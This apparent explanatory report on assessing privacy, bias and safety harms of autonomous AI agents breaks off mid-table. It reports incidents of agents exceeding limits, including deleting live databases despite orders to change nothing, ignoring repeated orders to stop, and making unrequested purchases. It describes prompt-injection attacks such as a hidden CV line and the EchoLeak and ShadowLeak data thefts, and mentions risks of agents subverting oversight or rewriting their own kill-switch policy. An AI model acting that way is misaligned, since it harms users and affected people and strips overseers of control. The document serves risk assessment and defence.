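# Privacy, bias and safety risks of autonomous AI agents: how each harm is assessed and governed

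## What AI agents are and how they can cause harm

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools, with limited supervision. A chatbot can draft a rejection letter, and a person then decides whether to send it. An agent with access to the employer's mail account can draft the letter, choose who receives it and send it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the AI company OpenAI, treats the difference as a matter of degree. Software is more agentic if it can reach more complex goals in more complex settings, copes better with the unexpected and needs less supervision.

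Large companies have taken up agents faster than small ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) describes a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Willingness to leave agents unsupervised seems less settled. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), an article on the news site VentureBeat, covers organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents said they let some changes to live systems go through on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year, down from 75% in July. Both figures include respondents who only plan to do this, so the share doing it now must be lower.

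Employers now use agents for recruitment, among other jobs. A recruitment agent could receive a vacancy from an employer, read the applications, search the web for further candidates, rank everyone, write to the most promising and book their interviews. Products close to this exist. According to the AI Agent Index's *LinkedIn Talent Agents* entry, LinkedIn intends its agents to create job postings and candidate search filters, manage the pipeline of candidates, draft messages and schedule interviews. HR Brew (2025) reported, from LinkedIn's own count, that more than 500 companies and 8,000 early users had tried its Hiring Assistant in roughly the first year, and that those customers reviewed 62% fewer profiles. The reduction is a selling point, but it also means that people looked at far fewer of the candidates.

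### The parts of an agent

The recruiting agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, that takes in text and produces text. Its instructions set out its task and limits, such as shortlisting ten people and never discussing salary. Its memory stores material from earlier steps or vacancies, so the agent can write to a candidate in June about an application from March. Planning is the model's ability to break the vacancy down into steps. Tools let the agent use the applicant database, web search, a mailbox and a calendar.

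The model can change a calendar only through the software around it. It produces text requesting a booking, the software turns that text into a command, and the calendar's reply goes back to the model as more text. The model uses that reply to produce the next step, and the loop repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

Many systems link several agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes three common arrangements. Agents can work in sequence, each handing its output to the next; a supervising agent can call on specialists; or agents can work at the same time and pass tasks among themselves. One advantage of splitting the recruiting work between a screening agent and a scheduling agent is that the scheduler needs no access to application forms. But linked agents often share memory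 and half-finished work, so a medical detail from a form can still reach the scheduler.

Each part of an agent can fail in its own way. The plan can be based on a misunderstanding of what the employer wanted. The model can call the wrong tool, give the right tool the wrong input, or call a tool that does not exist. But a list of parts is a poor guide to what an agent might do, because one tool can allow many different actions and several tools can allow the same one. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) therefore propose assessing agents by their capabilities, meaning the actions they can carry out unaided, such as sending official messages or changing files.

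### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space is the set of actions it is able and permitted to take. Its autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself when and how to act. The two vary independently. One employer might give the recruiting agent a lot of autonomy but a small action space, letting it judge applications however it likes but giving it no way to write to anyone or change a record. Another might connect it to the mailbox, the database and the calendar, which gives it a large action space, but limit its autonomy with a fixed procedure in which a recruiter confirms every step.

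An agent's tools and permissions determine its action space, the set of actions it can take. This space depends on whether a tool can reach only a sealed-off test environment, the employer's own systems or the outside world, and whether it can change data or only read it. The action space is hard to list for agents that operate a computer through the screen, clicking and typing as a person would. An agent's autonomy depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a person steps in.

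The distinction helps assessors judge how severe a harm would be separately from how likely it is. IMDA lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that affect severity, and autonomy among those that affect likelihood. Access to outside systems affects both, because it lets the recruiting agent send data out and lets hostile material in.

The same product can run at different levels of autonomy, so an assessor has to examine the agent as the employer has configured it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and placed them on a five-level scale of autonomy, from agents whose user directs every step to agents whose user only watches. Agents that work through a web browser were mostly at the two most autonomous levels, while chat assistants that wait for the next prompt were lower. Many products covered several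 levels. For example, Breeze, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot, requires approval of actions by default, but an agent triggered automatically by a change in the data can run in the background without approval.

### Three harms in one recruiting round

Suppose an applicant explains a gap in her employment by mentioning cancer treatment, and the agent copies the explanation into a calendar invitation for six people when it books her interview. A privacy violation is collecting, inferring, using or passing on information about a person in a way that breaks the law or the norms of the setting it came from. The agent has violated the applicant's privacy because she disclosed her illness to explain the gap, and the agent passed it on in a different setting. If the agent instead found her name on a patients' forum and recorded a probable diagnosis in her file, it would violate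 her privacy by collecting and inferring health information, even before any colleague saw it.

In the same round, the agent ranks applicants over fifty below younger applicants with equivalent records. This decision is biased because it unjustifiably disadvantages people for belonging to a group. A disadvantage counts as bias only if it is unjustified, since every ranking disadvantages someone, and a requirement that the job really demands may disadvantage one group more than another. A decision can also be biased without involving age or sex directly. X0PA, a recruitment software company whose practice IMDA describes, warns its users that agents can misread unusual career paths and give less reliable evaluations of candidates with little recorded history. Such errors could plausibly fall disproportionately on people who are returning from years of caring for relatives or have recently arrived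 from abroad.

Then, while clearing out duplicate entries, the agent deletes the applicant database. This is a safety failure, an action by an agent that causes damage or exceeds its authority through error, manipulation or pursuit of the wrong goal. A job offer sent without permission would also count, even if the new employee turned out well. In a similar case in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a company founder's live database despite an explicit order to change nothing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 695 incidents collected from two public repositories.

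Official lists of harms use narrower categories, and a single action can fall under more than one. If the agent deleted only the job applications that mentioned a disability, the deletion would be both a safety failure and a biased decision.

### What changes when a model acts

Language models were already making errors, repeating prejudices and leaking data before anyone connected them to email accounts. According to Staufer and colleagues, agents differ in how they cause harm. A chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause it directly, without a person in between who might catch the mistake.

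Sometimes an agent acts too fast for anyone to stop it. In another case that Wang and colleagues gathered, a coding agent running in the software Cursor deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even a slow action can be over before the agent's owner hears of it. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Noticing in time may not help either. When an agent running on the open-source platform OpenClaw started mass-deleting a Gmail inbox, repeated orders to stop had no effect. Similarly, if the recruiting agent sent a batch of two hundred rejections, the recruiter could apologise afterwards but could not take back those that candidates had already read.

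Errors also pass from step to step. If the recruiting agent misreads a qualification date of 2012 as 2021, the candidate appears to have nine years' less experience, drops down the ranking, is rejected and loses the interview slot to someone else. Each later step was correct given the one before, so checking the rejection letter alone would not reveal the mistake. Wang and colleagues include a case where such an error reached more than 170 applications before anyone noticed. An agent from the company Lovable had written an access check backwards, so it admitted the people it should have blocked.

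Some of the people harmed by agents never chose to deal with one. When Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, the customers who lost the service had not used Kiro. Another agent published a post accusing a volunteer open-source maintainer of discrimination after he turned down its contribution. The recruiting agent can affect such people from its first web search, because it ranks candidates who never applied. They may not learn that software contacted them. For 21 of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI.

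It is much harder to say how often these harms occur. Wang and colleagues studied only incidents that reached public repositories, and they draw no conclusions about frequency from them. Their evidence does suggest that close supervision does not remove the problem. They coded 453 of the 695 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that the user was involved at each contribution, and all twelve of their failure types occurred at both low and high autonomy. The failures took a different form in the more autonomous cases, where the harm could spread further and was harder to undo.

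### Attack, malfunction and misuse

The calendar invitation that revealed an applicant's illness could have had any of three causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. It may have been a malfunction, in which nobody intended the disclosure but the agent failed to treat a medical detail as sensitive. It may have been an attack, in which an outsider manipulated the agent into releasing the information. Or it may have been misuse, in which a manager with legitimate access told the agent to find out which applicants were ill. Shavit and colleagues draw much the same distinction, calling the three categories failure, vulnerability and abuse. Khoo and colleagues add faults in the tools, such as a database connection that does not check whether the person behind a request has permission. Such a fault is also a malfunction, but improving the model will not fix it.

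The most characteristic attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads and the agent wrongly treats it as instructions. This works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. For example, a job candidate could add a line to a CV in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system to rank the document first. A recruiter wouldn't see the line, but the agent would read it with the rest of the file. Web pages can also contain injected instructions. Staufer and colleagues report that security researchers found several such weaknesses in Perplexity's Comet browser during 2025, including one where the agent could execute the content of a malicious page as commands.

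The harm an injected instruction can do depends on which actions the agent can take. A hidden instruction can make the results unfair if the agent only ranks applicants, but if the agent can also read the database and send email, an attacker could use the instruction to request every applicant's file.

Much of the testing of AI agents focuses on attacks, which can leave other failures untested. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares its catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. An attacker triggers every one of the test cases, yet the catalogue contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker. An employer whose recruiting agent resisted all 1,054 attacks would have learned little about whether it might delete a database during normal use. Many events in the catalogue did no damage. Of the 336 records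 in which an agent built on generative AI acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm.

The causes can also combine. A hidden line in a CV is an attack, but whether it causes harm may depend on whether an employer carelessly gave the agent too much access. The people responsible for the attack and for the access work in different organisations.

### The parties involved

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent. The recruiting agent will often have two developers, one that trained the language model and one that built recruiting software on top of it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use, here the employer. The user is the person who gives the agent its tasks, such as one of the employer's recruiters. The affected person is anyone who experiences the effects of the agent's actions, here the applicant, the candidate it found on the web, or the former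 manager it emailed for a reference.

Writers divide these roles differently. Shavit and colleagues call a company that builds an application on someone else's model a system deployer, while others would call it a developer. IMDA puts firms that supply platforms and tools in a separate category. One organisation can hold several roles at once, as an employer does when it builds its own agent.

Responsibility for a harm is hard to assign because several parties could usually have prevented it, and each can blame the others. In a hypothetical example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have made the purchase himself, and the airline could have required a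 human's consent.

When a business builds an agent from a supplier's kit, neither party may fully understand the agent. Staufer and colleagues observe that the supplier cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. An employer that builds an agent this way may be unable to explain why it ranked one job applicant below another. IMDA nonetheless holds the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee those agents, accountable for what the agents do. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. The job applicant had no say in the agent's model, permissions or instructions, and may know only the employer's name.

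## Choosing which harms to assess

Before testing its recruiting agent, an employer has to decide which harms to test for. Several organisations have published lists it could start from. The lists overlap, but a harm with its own heading on one can be a detail on another or missing altogether. An assessor who uses only one list may therefore miss harms that the others include.

### Four lists to start from

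Singapore's IMDA has the shortest list, with five types of harmful outcome. An erroneous action is a mistake in the agent's ordinary work, such as scheduling an interview for the wrong date. An unauthorised action goes beyond what the agent is allowed to do, such as skipping an approval that company policy requires. Biased or unfair actions lead to unfair outcomes for different groups, for example in hiring decisions. Data breaches expose or alter sensitive data, either because an attacker exploited the agent or because the agent failed to recognise the data as sensitive. Disruption to connected systems includes deleting a company's live code and flooding another system with requests.

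The AI Risk Repository of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is far longer. Peter Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and found that most of them fitted into 24 types. The repository covers every kind of AI, so it includes environmental harm, the centralisation of power and harm to AI systems themselves as well as discrimination and loss of privacy. Two studies from 2026 use the 24 types, one to survey experts and the other to classify incidents, so experts' concerns can be roughly compared with actual incidents.

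Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a third list, which is specific to agents. Their Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, released in February 2026, extends the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST. Its risks include agents that subvert human oversight, copy themselves, collude, or pass misinformation from one to the next, according to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a critical commentary on the profile.

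The fourth list comes from *AgentDoG* (2026), in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory presents software that reviews an agent's steps and diagnoses unsafe ones. The researchers needed precise labels to train and test the software, so they describe each risk by its source, the way the agent fails and the real-world harm that results. They distinguish ten kinds of harm.

Privacy and bias each have a clear counterpart on the Singapore, MIT and Shanghai lists, while safety takes in many more headings:

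| Harm | IMDA | MIT repository (examples) | *AgentDoG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | Data breaches involving personal data | Loss of privacy | Privacy and confidentiality harm |
| Biased decision | Biased or unfair actions | Discrimination | Fairness, equity and allocative harm |
| Safety failure | Erroneous actions; unauthorised actions; disruption to connected systems | Security vulnerabilities; lack of robustness; AI misalignment | Financial, physical, psychological and reputational harm; harm to system security and public services; failure to do the job properly |
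| Outside all three | None of the five types | Fraud and scams; weapons; centralisation of power; unemployment; environmental harm | Harm to the information ecosystem and society |

Most of the agent-specific risks in the Berkeley profile would go in the safety row. An agent that subverts oversight or copies itself has exceeded its authority, and one that acts on another agent's false statement has made an error. Collusion is harder to place. IMDA describes pricing agents at different companies that observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to. Customers would pay more, even though no agent had leaked data, singled out a group or exceeded its permissions.

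The rows also leave out some differences in scope. IMDA's data breaches include breaches of trade secrets, which may not involve personal information. But it defines a breach as the exposure or manipulation of data, so its list has no obvious place for the agent that finds an applicant on a patients' forum and infers her diagnosis. The Shanghai definition of privacy harm includes misuse of personal information, so it would probably cover this case.

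Part of the bottom row is deliberate misuse. If a fraudster uses an agent to run a scam, the agent has made no error and nobody has manipulated it, so the fraud is not a safety failure in the sense used here. Unemployment and the centralisation of power are left out because they build up from the decisions of many organisations, and no test of one agent would reveal them. The five types also don't cover a risk closer to the employer, which is that staff lose basic skills. IMDA warns elsewhere in its framework that this can happen once agents take over entry-level work, and that staff may then be unable to do the work by hand when the agent fails. A recruitment team that has stopped reading applications runs this risk.

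### Sorting by cause or by consequence

Suppose a CV contains a hidden instruction, and the recruiting agent follows it by emailing every applicant's CV to an outside address. On Singapore's list, this is a data breach and also an unauthorised action, because nobody permitted the agent to send the files.

The same event could fit under at least three headings in the MIT repository: loss of privacy, security vulnerabilities, and risks from malicious actors. The compilers assigned each risk to the single most relevant heading, although they knew that the headings overlapped. The choice of heading affects any later count. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses the MIT types to classify the risks that companies disclose to investors. It places a warning by Meta about prompt injection under security vulnerabilities, which it counts as system failures. An assessor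 who followed that example would not count the emailed CVs as a privacy incident.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a list of risks for AI audits, has a separate category for agents. The case of the emailed CVs would fit that category's subgroup for autonomous actions and tool use. That heading identifies the kind of system involved but doesn't prompt an auditor to ask whose CVs the agent sent.

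The Shanghai researchers designed their taxonomy to avoid such confusion by labelling the source of a risk, the agent's failure and the resulting harm separately. They object that earlier lists put prompt injection and unauthorised access in the same category, although prompt injection is a source of risk. When a prompt injection leads to unauthorised access, their scheme records the injection as the source, an action beyond the agent's proper privileges as the failure, and damage to privacy and confidentiality as the harm. The boundaries are still not always clear, since the introduction to *AgentDoG* treats unauthorised access as a consequence and a later passage treats it as a form of behaviour.

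Allmendinger and colleagues record the kind of harm separately from who or what suffers it, which can be an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature. The emailed CVs harm both the applicants, whose details a stranger now has, and the employer, which may face complaints. An assessment that recorded only the employer's losses could rate the event as minor if few applicants complained.

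Assessors do better to start with the consequence than the cause, because an agent could leak the same CVs through a malfunction or because a dishonest manager told it to. The cause then determines the test. Assessors give the agent hidden instructions to test for attacks, ordinary tasks to test for malfunctions, and improper requests from a legitimate user to test for misuse. Combining three harms with three causes gives nine cases, and some are easy to overlook. For example, assessors tend to think of bias as a malfunction, so they may overlook a manager who tells the agent to prefer younger applicants, or a web page with a hidden instruction to reject graduates of a women's college.

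### A harm can be on the list and go untested

In version 1.0 of its framework, published in January 2026, IMDA named biased hiring decisions among the outcomes that organisations should be aware of. It then suggested four things to test before an agent goes into use:

- **Task execution:** whether the agent completes its task accurately.
- **Policy compliance:** whether it follows set procedures and asks for human approval when it should.
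- **Tool calls:** whether it calls the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order.
- **Robustness:** how it responds to errors and unusual cases.

A recruiting agent could pass all four tests and still rank applicants over fifty below equally qualified younger ones. It would pass by producing a shortlist, waiting for the recruiter's approval, searching the right database and recovering when the calendar failed to respond. IMDA warns that agents can call tools in a biased way, but its suggested test of tool calls does not compare how an agent treats different groups. Checking accuracy would not necessarily help either, because an agent that repeated an old prejudice would score well if the employer judged accuracy by its own past hiring decisions.

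Version 1.5, from May 2026, leaves the four suggestions unchanged. IMDA added that biased output from language models can lead to biased actions by agents, and it now recommends running each test several times to check that the same input gives a consistent result. It also added case studies from companies and government bodies. Some describe privacy tests, such as whether users could extract business data they had no right to see, or whether an agent left irrelevant personal details out of applications for social assistance. The two case studies on recruitment, from X0PA and the software company Workday, describe human approval, explanations of the agent's recommendations and information for users, but no test for bias.

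IMDA suggests the four tests and expects organisations to keep using established tests for language models, which may include tests for bias. But testing what a model writes would not necessarily show whom an agent contacts or whose interview it books first. IMDA's framework also recommends repeating tests with minor changes to the input. An employer could change an applicant's age or name, and the repeated tests would then begin to measure bias as well as stability.

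An assessor can check any list of harms by asking, for each one, what test would detect it, what result would count as a failure and who ran the test. If the employer has no answers for a harm, it has acknowledged that harm but not assessed it.

### Familiar risks or new ones

The usefulness of existing tests depends partly on whether agents bring new risks. "The risks themselves are familiar," IMDA writes, because agents inherit the known weaknesses of ordinary software and language models. But these faults appear differently in agents, where an invented fact can lead to a wrong plan. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), likewise presents the framework as an extension of one Singapore introduced in 2020.

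The Berkeley researchers put more weight on what has changed. They argue that traditional model-centred approaches cannot adequately address the risks of agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Bay Area Science's notice for the profile's launch event, *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, states that agents present "many of the same risks" as other advanced AI, but that their ability to operate independently creates new challenges. The two sides therefore agree on many of the risks and differ mainly on how much of the existing method an assessor can keep.

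Some supposedly new risks look like old ones with larger consequences. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* gives the example of an agent that has permission to delete files and interprets an instruction too broadly. Software has misread instructions before, but it usually couldn't choose what to delete. The taxonomy also describes a network of agents with conflicting objectives that behaves in a way none of the agents was meant to, which is harder to explain as a familiar fault.

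Singapore's revision moves some way towards the Berkeley view. In version 1.5, IMDA added a section on multi-agent systems, with cases such as a customer-service agent that offers refunds while a revenue agent blocks them. IMDA says that whether such systems create different kinds of risk is still under study. But it also warns that they can behave in ways that nobody could predict by testing each agent alone. This is a strong reason to add tests of the whole system, even if every individual fault is familiar.

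The Stanford commentator accepts that the Berkeley profile identifies real risks, but argues that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address" because the profile still relies on an approach designed for single models, a tension acknowledged in the profile. In the example from the commentary's title, a kill switch, a means of shutting an agent down, offers little protection if the agent can rewrite the policy that governs it. This objection doesn't change the Berkeley list of risks, but it gives an assessor reason to ask whether the recruiting agent can change its own permissions or approval rules.

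An employer with a single recruiting agent can reasonably start with the familiar harms and adapt existing tests to the agent's actions. If the agent shares memory with other agents or hands work to them, the employer also needs to test the agents together.

### The harms that experts rank highest

An assessor with a long list of risks has to set priorities, and one way is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 specialists on the 24 MIT types. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant,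 for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

Assuming that organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, five types had the highest expected severity. The average scores were almost identical, running only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, but the estimated chances of catastrophe differed more:

- dangerous AI capabilities, 21.5%
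- weapons and cyberattacks, 21.0%
- centralisation of power, 18.0%
- competition between developers or states, 16.6%
- false information, 12.8%

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. When they assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures, only five risks stayed above 10%, though none fell below 5%. These figures are averages of personal judgements, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading them as real-world frequencies. They described the countermeasures only briefly, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

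Neither loss of privacy nor discrimination is among the top five. That is a weak reason for an employer to give them less attention, because the experts were judging harm to the world from AI of every kind. A recruiting agent is unlikely to contribute to a weapons programme, but it routinely handles personal data and compares people. The risk also depends on where AI is used. For example, the experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to both harms.

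Experts in the study judged users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, yet they placed most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. The job applicant is in the first group and has little influence over which harms are assessed, so a list drawn up only by the employer and its supplier may leave out the harms that matter most to her.

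### The harms that reach the record

Assessors can also use past incidents to set priorities. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three public databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in which AI had contributed to harm. They used language models to sort the incidents into the MIT types, and the labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100. The collection covers all kinds of AI, including driver-assistance systems, and does not list incidents involving agents separately.

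The 1,901 incidents in the study's subtitle are those involving a company that had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the event. The researchers selected them to test whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI goes on to cause. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of this subset, partly because many reports of misuse do not name the organisation that provided or deployed the system. The share of incidents in the MIT group for AI system safety rises from 13% in the full collection to 30% in the subset. Judging AI harm from the subset alone would therefore make these failures seem nearly four times as common as misuse, when misuse is about three times as common in the full collection.

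The harms that experts rank highest only partly match those recorded most often. The 43% for malicious uses includes scams and disinformation as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so it does not show how common the gravest cases are. Centralisation of power is among the experts' top five but accounts for just 40 of the 1,901 incidents. Databases record events, and power usually shifts gradually, without a single event to report. Experts were also estimating the chance of catastrophes that have not happened yet. The low counts therefore do not refute the experts, though the common harms are still serious for the people who suffer them.

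The databases also depend on the news media, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large companies in English-speaking countries. Five companies account for 76% of the 1,901 cases. OpenAI is not included in these cases because it does not file with the Commission, although the researchers linked it to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet.

Companies' own disclosures do little to fill the gaps. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents, and in half of them no company involved had disclosed even the general type of risk, before or after the incident. Companies had left out the relevant type in 33% of system failures, in more than half of privacy and discrimination incidents, and in 98% of harms to society such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies include a harm in their filings once somebody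 can make them pay for it. Disclosure has improved for privacy and discrimination since 2024, but it remains weaker among companies that only deploy AI, such as an employer that buys a recruiting agent. These companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only provided the system.

These percentages depend on the choice of list. When the researchers replaced the 24 types with the repository's seven broader groups, the share of undisclosed incidents fell from 50% to 42%. If a company's mention of any AI harm counted as disclosure, the share would be 26%.

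Records of harm are especially likely to be incomplete in recruitment. An employer will notice within hours if an agent deletes the applicant database, and may have to explain the loss. But if the agent ranks older applicants too low, each of them receives an ordinary rejection and cannot compare it with anyone else's. The bias is visible only in the full set of decisions, which the employer holds, so a lack of reported cases is no reason to leave bias out of the assessment.

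## Testing an agent for privacy violations

An agent can violate someone's privacy while doing what its user asked. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which an agent running on OpenClaw leaked passwords, health information and company secrets. There were 87 privacy failures across 240 tasks, and in 67 of them the agent also completed the task. Checking only whether the agent completed each task would therefore have missed most of the failures.

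### When passing on information is a violation

Recruitment depends on sharing personal information, so an assessor cannot count every disclosure as a leak. Most current tests rely instead on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that each social setting has its own norms for gathering and sharing information, and that breaking those norms violates privacy. Nissenbaum (2007) presented the theory as a framework for evaluating information flows, not as a full definition of privacy. An assessor still has to work out the norms of a particular setting.

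The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person it is about), the type of information and the terms on which someone shared it. Suppose an applicant sends the employer a doctor's note to explain why she needs a later interview, and the recruiting agent forwards the note to the manager who will interview her. This is a violation, because the manager needs a new date and not a diagnosis. But a change to any one of the five could make the flow acceptable:

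| Parameter | In this flow | A change that could make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, acting for the recruiter | The applicant sends the note to the manager herself |
| Recipient | The interviewing manager | The note goes to the occupational health adviser |
| Subject | The applicant | The note is about the manager's own health |
| Type of information | A diagnosis and treatment dates | The agent passes on only the dates when she is free |
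| Terms | She supplied the note to get a later interview | She asked the recruiter to tell the manager |

A filter that searches for medical words would treat several of these cases alike. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent emails John's manager that John is talking to other companies about a job. If the agent found this in John's private calendar, the email violates his privacy. If it came from the transcript of a meeting that the manager attended, the same sentence could be acceptable.

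### Five routes to a violation

An agent can violate privacy simply by collecting more than its task needs. One cause is missing information. A recruiting agent that cannot find a candidate's current salary, for example, might open an old payroll file if it can reach one. *GapLeak* (2026) found that when web agents lacked information they needed, they turned to sources they had no authority to use, and that manipulated guidance on a website then induced them to disclose what they had gathered. It also found that instructing agents to use only what the task required reduced these disclosures but did not eliminate them.

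An agent can also infer a sensitive fact, or give a recipient enough to infer it. In the pilot study by Staab and colleagues, an agenda never mentioned a confidential audit, but its references to procedural deviations and "remediation actions" revealed the audit to the manager under review. In another case, an agent used the vague phrase "medical hardship" in a message to a hospital's billing staff, who could look up the person's clinical records. Whether a message leaks depends on what the recipient already knows. For example, a colleague who knows the local hospital's clinic days could learn something from a list of mornings when a candidate is unavailable.

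Memory carries information from one setting to another. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models stored facts about invented people and asked them to write messages on those people's behalf. One message to an employer's benefits coordinator included a divorce case number, and one to a hospital emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus. The recruiting agent could make the same mistake in June with something an applicant disclosed in March.

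Sometimes the agent needs the information but sends it to the wrong person. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentCIScope* with a recruitment case. A recruiting coordinator asked an agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to email an engineering manager about the current candidates. The manager was entitled to know each candidate's status and qualifications, but the agent also told him about one man's criminal record from 2017. Nobody had asked for the record, but the instructions called for a complete and precise email in the wording of the source documents, one of which contained the background check. This kind of mistake is easy to make in calendar descriptions and group threads, because the agent may not check everyone who can read them.

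The remaining route is theft through prompt injection. The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's emails and files. An attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions, and the victim did not have to click on anything (*EchoLeak*, 2025). When Copilot retrieved the email while working for its user, the instructions could make it collect other data and put it in a web address. The user's software then contacted that address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

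Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it and reported no known use against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to Gmail, which worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have found any trace of the theft in its own browser or device records.

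EchoLeak needed an agent that read material from strangers, had access to private data and could send data out. The recruiting agent meets all three conditions. Such an agent can also cause harm unrelated to privacy, and safety tests cover that harm.

### How to run a privacy test

An assessor starts by mapping every place where the agent can read personal information, every place where it can write, and who can see what it writes. Guo and colleagues found that calendars were on average the leakiest source of information, while WhatsApp was the leakiest destination. For a recruiting agent, the map should also include its memory, its web searches and any other agent it works with.

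Next, the evaluator writes test cases that contain both information the agent should pass on and information it should withhold. Staab and colleagues list who is allowed to know each sensitive fact and hide the list from the agent. They also check that the agent could complete every task without a leak, and they avoid labels such as "confidential" because real emails seldom carry them. In one recruitment case, the manager should receive the candidate's experience and interview time, but not the doctor's note in the same email thread. In a companion case, the occupational health adviser should receive the note. Without the companion case, an agent that withheld all medical information would appear to understand who may see it.

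The agent then has to carry out the whole task. Asking the model whether it would be right to share something takes much less work, but its answer may not match what it does. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 98% of such questions correctly but leaked information in 26% of cases when it had to write the message. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap, but its comparison appears to contain a mistake, because its figures for privacy in action are identical to the agents' task-completion scores. Using the privacy scores from the paper's main results, GPT-4o still did worse in action (64%) than when asked (92%), while Llama 3.3 did better in action (88%) than when asked (82%).

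The assessor should inspect every tool call as well as the final answer. The recruiting agent may finish with a harmless "I've updated the manager" after leaking data in an earlier email or search query. Zharmagambetov and colleagues therefore check the text of each action. Checking only outgoing messages would still miss an agent that collects more data than it needs. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users, separately measures what an agent gathers and what it writes to private and shared memory. To test for data theft, an assessor can place an invented applicant's file in a sealed test system, add a CV with a hidden instruction, and check whether the agent sends out any of the file.

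Finally, the assessor scores leakage together with task success, because an agent that refuses every request never leaks. In *PiSAs*, a run fails if the agent leaks something or doesn't gather something it needed. Most tests use another language model as the judge, which introduces some error. When Guo and colleagues compared their judge with human annotations on 50 tasks, the two agreed on whether a leak had occurred in 92% of the tasks. This is good enough for comparing agents, but people should read a sample of the transcripts, including some that the judge passed.

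The result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that extra training that looks harmless, such as training a model to be more helpful, can weaken its ability to tell which memories belong in a message. An employer should therefore repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

### What the tests have found

*PrivacyLens* is now mainly of historical interest. Its 493 cases come from US privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from the public. Each case supplies the agent's earlier steps, so the model only has to write the last message. *AgentDAM* went further by running 246 complete tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a software development platform. Later tests added memory, longer series of tasks and more applications. For example, *CI-Work* (2026) covers five directions of information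 flow within and beyond a company.

| Test | What the agent or model did | Models tested | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
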